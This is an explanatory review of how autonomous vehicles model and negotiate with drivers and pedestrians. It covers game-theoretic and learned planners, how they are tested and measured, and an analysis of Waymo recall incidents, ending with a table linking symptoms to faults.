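*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a structured description of the road users, what they are doing and which of them are in conflict. The model infers what the other road users intend and chooses a manoeuvre, such as turning left ahead of an oncoming car. The system then tries random variations of the path, selects the best, and displays a short message on the outside of the AV.

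In a driving simulator, this system outperformed traditional methods on safety, comfort and efficiency. Its decisions seemed highly human-like in a test modelled on the Turing test. Human-like decisions don't establish that other drivers can coordinate with the system, since two people can also misjudge each other at a gap in traffic.

The system decides which conflicts are risky by comparing arrival times, calculated as distance divided by speed. If one car is 20 metres from the crossing point and another is 24, both travelling at 10 metres per second, they will arrive 0.4 seconds apart. Dong and colleagues note that the measure becomes unreliable when cars are nearly stationary. This includes cars whose drivers are creeping forward to negotiate a gap.

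### What companies have published

In Waymo's MotionLM paper, Seff and colleagues leave the model's use in a planner to future work, so the paper doesn't establish how Waymo's taxis make decisions. Apple's Gigaflow paper describes its training method in detail, but the experiments were all in simulation. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the self-driving truck company Plus describes driving as a multiplayer game. It reports that it trains its trucks through self-play because the most dangerous interactions are too rare to learn from ordinary driving.

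These publications don't reveal how a deployed AV weighs a delay against a crash, how sure it must be that someone will yield before it goes, or whether its forecasts depend on its own plan. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a hesitant AV has misread the other driver or has correctly followed a cautious payoff function.

### Choosing between explicit and learned models

Explicit games once had a clear advantage because they needed little data. Arbis and Dixit fitted their game to 397 merges, while MotionLM learned from more than 100,000 recordings totaling about 570 hours. Self-play has reduced this advantage by replacing recordings with simulated driving, though engineers still have to supply a map and payoffs.

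Explicit games remain easier to explain than learned policies. If an AV goes when it should have waited, an engineer can check the payoff it assigned to a crash and its estimate of how likely the other driver was to yield. Understanding a learned policy takes experiments, such as hiding the stop lines in Tartu. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed vehicles from a scene one at a time to see which ones affected their policy's actions. Bayesian iterative best response falls in between, because an engineer can inspect how the game changed each path's weight but not why the predictor proposed those paths.

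Self-play can create rare encounters that a fleet of cars might not record for years, but the policy learns only from what the simulator contains. The simulated pedestrians in Tartu followed fixed paths whatever the cars did. When one was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in only 39% of tests. Even without recordings of a situation, an explicit game can represent a pedestrian who reacts to the car, but it will mispredict one who hasn't seen the car.

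Gigaflow's learned policy beat specialised planners on three benchmarks, while adding a game to learned predictions helped most with lane changes in dense traffic. These results don't settle the choice between a learned policy and an explicit game. An engineer could reasonably use a learned policy for routine driving and an explicit game for contested gaps, but the AV would then need to recognise reliably, in advance, when another road user was going to compete for a gap.

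## Testing the model against people and the vehicle in traffic

A model of an encounter can go through five kinds of test, each closer to real traffic than the one before:

1. Fit: the modeller adjusts the model until it reproduces recorded encounters.
2. Prediction: the modeller stops adjusting and compares the model with encounters that played no part in the fitting.
3. Reactive simulation: the AV drives among simulated road users who respond to it.
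4. Experiments: people meet the vehicle in a simulator or on a closed track, and the researchers control how it behaves.
5. Supervised driving: the vehicle drives in ordinary traffic with someone on board who can take over.

Rahmani and colleagues call a simulation open-loop if the model produces a whole path from one starting observation, and closed-loop if it receives new observations at every step and can react to them. Replayed traffic falls between the two because only the AV can react.

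### The same behaviour from different payoffs

Suppose that researchers film the narrow gap and find that each car goes in 10% of encounters. They want to infer how bad a crash is for the drivers. They use the quantal response model, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and assume that both drivers go equally often. If a crash costs *C* seconds and each driver goes with probability *p*, going is worth −*Cp* and yielding 2*p* − 6. The model then requires

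λ × ((*C* + 2)*p* − 6) = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

where λ is the driver's sensitivity to payoffs. When *p* is 10%, the right-hand side is 2.2. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, so every crash cost above 58 seconds has a sensitivity that fits perfectly:

| Crash cost (seconds) | Sensitivity (per second) | Each car goes | Each car goes if a standoff costs 12 instead of 6 | Driver goes if the other car always yields |
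|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Unlimited (no mistakes) | 10% | 18.2% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 10% | 14.3% | 96% |
| 200 | 0.155 | 10% | 12.0% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 10% | 10.2% | 52% |

In every row, both cars yield in 81% of encounters, exactly one goes in 18% and both go in 1%. Filming the same gap for another year would give a more precise estimate of the 10% chance that a driver goes, but it would not show whether drivers mind crashes a little and rarely err, or mind them a lot and err often.

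If the AV always yields, the first row predicts that the other driver will take the gap every time, while the last row predicts a standoff in almost half of encounters. The two rows fit equally well, so an engineer could not use fit to choose between them.

To separate the rows, the researchers need to change the conditions, for example by adding a second gap where the penalty for a standoff is twice as large. With about 90 driver decisions at that gap, the difference between the first and last rows would be twice its standard error. Separating the last two rows would take about 1,200 decisions. The researchers could also vary something that affects mistakes but not payoffs, such as how early the drivers can see each other.

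The 3-second crash cost from the 2026 pedestrian trial has this weakness too. The fitted model had no term for mistakes, and a model with one might have fitted the same behaviour with a much higher crash cost.

### A game fitted to four intersections

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the first three tests to a game-theoretic model in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They used recordings of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three with traffic lights and one without. In the model, each driver tries to travel at a preferred speed, stay in lane, drive smoothly, keep a gap to the car ahead and avoid crossing traffic, but sees the other cars with a delay. The researchers estimated up to ten parameters for each vehicle, including the weights on these aims and the length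 of the delay.

The fitted game reproduced the paths of 819 vehicles with an average error of 1.00 metre, but during fitting the model was given the end point and end time of each recorded path. Two variants without a game did almost as well, with errors of 1.03 and 1.05 metres. In the independent variant, each vehicle plans against a fixed forecast of the others, as the usual driving software does. In the cooperative variant, all the vehicles minimise their total cost.

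The models differed noticeably in accuracy only when predicting vehicles that had not been used to fit them. The comparison also included SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses priority rules, and a model based on inverse reinforcement learning. The first two error columns below cover 96 vehicles left out of the fitting. The other two come from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly predicted a tenth of the original recordings using parameters estimated from the rest.

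| Average position error (metres) | End point known | Only the route known | Cross-validation: another vehicle nearby | Cross-validation: no vehicle nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 4.33 | 7.42 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent variant | 4.41 | 7.79 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative variant | 4.09 | 7.91 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 4.16 | 8.03 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 4.10 | 11.69 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

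When the models were given each vehicle's final position, no other model performed significantly better or worse than the game-theoretic model. When they were given only the route, as in a simulator, the game-theoretic model had the lowest error. Its error was lower than the independent variant's by 0.47 metres for vehicles with another vehicle nearby and by 0.07 metres for the rest, as would be expected if drivers anticipate one another.

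The advantage is still only about 6% of the error. Most of the error was in timing, partly because the recordings don't show when the lights changed. Average error is also a poor measure of performance in contested encounters, because they were rare. The left-out recordings contained only eight pairs in which one vehicle had to judge a gap in front of another. Given the end points, the game predicted the correct order in seven of them.

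Khakpour and colleagues could learn almost nothing from the recordings about the weight that drivers place on avoiding a predicted conflict, which is an important number. For 71% of the vehicles they checked, varying this weight from 10 to 1,000 hardly changed the fit. The narrow-gap problem appears here in real data, because the recorded vehicles usually kept so far apart that the weight seldom affected their paths.

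### What a model of drivers and pedestrians has to reproduce

A forecast that is certain to be wrong can have a lower average error than one that is sometimes right. Suppose that, two seconds into an encounter with a pedestrian, half of drivers are 5 metres past the crossing and the other half have stopped 5 metres before it. A forecast that puts every car on the crossing is always wrong by 5 metres, so its root-mean-square error is 5 metres. A forecast that picks one of the two real outcomes at random is exactly right half the time and 10 metres out otherwise, which gives an error of 7.1 metres.

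Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, therefore started from things people are known to do. They chose five and added psychological mechanisms to a simple model until it produced all of them:

| Behaviour | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a yielding car | Payoffs over the next half-second |
| A pedestrian sets off before the yielding car has stopped | Payoffs over the next half-second |
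| A driver brakes harder than necessary and stops short of the crossing | Long-term payoffs, and a belief that braking will influence the pedestrian |
| A driver speeds up to claim priority | The same |
| A pedestrian hesitates in front of a car that isn't yielding | Noisy perception of the car, added to the mechanisms above |

A driver who looks only half a second ahead has no reason to brake harder than necessary, but one who looks further ahead can see that harder braking will persuade the pedestrian to cross sooner, so the car can get going again sooner. Human drivers may therefore account for the other person's response when they plan, much as Sadigh's AV did, in this case to give way.

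Noisy perception leads to hesitation because the possible errors have unequal consequences. Suppose a pedestrian needs 2.5 seconds to cross and judges that the car is 3 seconds away, give or take a second. The pedestrian gains little if the car is actually 4 seconds away, but crossing could be fatal if it is 2 seconds away. A pedestrian who averages over both possibilities therefore has more reason to slow down than one who is certain the car is 3 seconds away.

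The researchers then compared the surviving versions with 7,200 trials in which 60 people crossed a virtual road. People tended to cross either early or once a yielding car had almost stopped. Only versions with two further mechanisms reproduced this pattern. One mechanism combines successive noisy observations into a running estimate, and the other delays a decision until the evidence for it passes a threshold.

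That experiment had helped to choose the model, so the next one was a harder test. In linked simulators, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times, with and without a zebra crossing and with different time gaps. The model predicted well how often the driver and the pedestrian each went first, although the researchers had not fitted it to these encounters.

Markkula and colleagues don't claim that the brain works exactly this way, and they acknowledge that a different theory might work equally well. Their modelled drivers asserted priority less strongly than real ones. The researchers also discarded parameter settings that tended to leave the modelled people stuck, so the model's success is little evidence about deadlocks. But if modelling an encounter between one driver and one pedestrian takes this many mechanisms, a simulator that leaves most of them out may train or test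 an AV against simulated people who behave quite unlike real pedestrians.

### Measures for the vehicle

An accurate model of people doesn't guarantee a good AV, so the vehicle needs measures of its own. Four cover most of what can go wrong in an encounter:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost | Each road user's travel time, minus the time the same trip would take with nobody else there | At the narrow gap, 4 seconds for a car that yields while the other goes |
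| Deadlocks | Encounters in which both sides wait longer than a set limit although either could go | Both cars yield and wait facing each other |
| Near misses | Encounters with a very short post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the shared space and the other entering it | One car leaves at 5.0 seconds and the other enters at 5.8, a margin of 0.8 seconds |
| Hard braking forced on others | The other road user's peak braking, beyond what they would have needed without the AV | An AV pulls out and stops 12 metres ahead of a car doing 10 metres per second, which must brake at 4.2 metres per second squared even if its driver reacts instantly |

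The tester should set the limits before the test and report the time lost by both the AV and other road users, because an AV that forces its way through every gap loses no time itself but delays everyone else. An AV that never goes first causes no near misses but may have many deadlocks.

Khakpour and colleagues used several of these measures in their third test. They shifted the arrival times of 12 recorded pairs of vehicles to create 93 much tighter conflicts, with the game controlling both vehicles. When they raised the conflict weight from 100 to 1,000, a value the recordings could not rule out, collisions fell from 43% of conflicts to 12%. The median peak braking also fell, from 2.5 to 1.9 metres per second squared, because the vehicles adjusted earlier. A stiffer penalty close to contact and a higher weight on smooth steering removed the remaining collisions without causing deadlocks.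 But both vehicles used the same model, so the result doesn't show that a human driver would leave as much room.

Companies also build simulated people for testing. Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo Made A Virtual Human Driver To Improve Its Robotaxis* that Waymo likened its virtual driver, ReD, to a behavioural crash dummy.

Experiments with real people need enough encounters to detect a difference between planners. If one planner deadlocks in 10% of encounters and another in 5%, a tester needs about 430 encounters with each to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Collisions are too rare for this approach. Even 3 million encounters without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about one in a million. Near misses and forced braking are therefore more useful early on, though the tester has to check that they predict collisions.

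When a supervisor intervenes during a drive, testers can't see what would have happened otherwise, so they have to estimate it in simulation. The supervisor can also change how people behave, as the operator did in the 2026 pedestrian trial.

### The record of deployed robotaxis

Waymo's recalls provide the most detailed public record of what goes wrong after deployment. One involved a mistake about another road user's intentions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

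Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus moved off because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions. It then updated the software to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way.

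In game-theoretic terms, the cars misjudged what the other driver wanted and acted on that guess even though the law already determined who should wait. The case also shows that a feature that makes an AV less passive, so that it doesn't obstruct traffic, can make it move when it should wait.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 such incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November 2025 that updates were in place. According to the recall report, the rollout ended on 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still without the new software.

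Waymo had a different problem on freeways, where its cars drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones because the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

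Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the problem returned, with 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. In another incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass California police who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where its cars had driven on them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 20 November, it announced two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was issued because vehicles entered closed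 freeway lanes, a problem for which Rivers reports no final fix. The other was issued because vehicles failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had already corrected.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, sees the police incident and the hand signals as evidence that driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of rules. That is true, but negotiating over who goes first and recognising an order from an officer holding back traffic are different social skills. More accurate payoffs or a better way to choose an equilibrium would not help a car that misses the order. The car has to recognise that the officer has temporarily replaced the usual rules.

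| Failure | What went wrong | Was it negotiation? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving off beside school buses | The car misjudged what the bus driver wanted | Partly, though the law had already settled who should wait |
| Entering freeway construction zones | The car missed the closure or ranked other hazards above it | No |
| Trying to pass a police traffic break | The car did not stay behind officers holding back traffic | No |
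| Moving despite an officer's hand signals | The car did not keep following a direction | No |

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentions an earlier recall because cars might mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle. This was a failure of prediction rather than negotiation, since a towed vehicle makes no decisions.

A San Francisco blackout may have been a clearer test of negotiation, because drivers at a junction with dead traffic lights have to work out among themselves who goes first. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo's cars had to come off the road because they could not operate without working signals. The brief account doesn't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the situation or failed to take turns.

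Recalls don't measure how well robotaxis negotiate, because regulators act on dangers and broken rules, and a ten-second standoff at a four-way stop is neither. Crash rates don't measure it either. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a car could achieve that partly by giving way more than it needs to. To judge negotiation, outsiders would need data from ordinary trips on time lost, deadlocks and forced braking.

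### From symptoms to faults

An engineer can often narrow down the fault from how a vehicle fails in traffic. The same symptom can have several causes, so for each symptom the table gives the modelling fault to check first and a test for it.

| Symptom | Fault to check first | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated false starts, with both sides setting off and stopping together | The model has no way of choosing an equilibrium | Start two copies level and see whether the order is ever settled |
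| The AV forces its way in and others brake hard | It assumes that it leads and that others can see its plan | Simulate drivers who notice the plan late or not at all |
| The AV never merges into dense traffic | Its forecast ignores the effect of its own movement | Move it over slightly and see whether the forecast changes |
| The AV waits although the other driver has clearly stopped | It ignores the stop as a signal, or demands too much certainty | Compare its estimate that the driver will yield with its break-even point |
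| The AV goes after a single sign of slowing | It plans only for the most likely type of driver | Give it drivers who slow for some other reason |
| It coordinates with its own copies but not with people | It has learned a convention that people don't share | Pair it with a different planner or human drivers |
| It does well on recordings but badly in live traffic | It mistakes correlation for influence, or has met only drivers who couldn't react | Randomise when it slows and compare the responses |
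| It comes too close to people who haven't seen it | It assumes that everyone is playing the game | Simulate a pedestrian who never responds |
| People step out in front of it more often each month | They have learned that it always yields | Compare new routes with long-established ones |
| It moves off when it should stay put | It puts its guess about the other driver above a fixed rule | Replay the scene with a different predicted intention |
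| It enters closed lanes or ignores an officer | Recognition or the ranking of hazards, not the game | Give it the correct description of the scene and see whether it stops |
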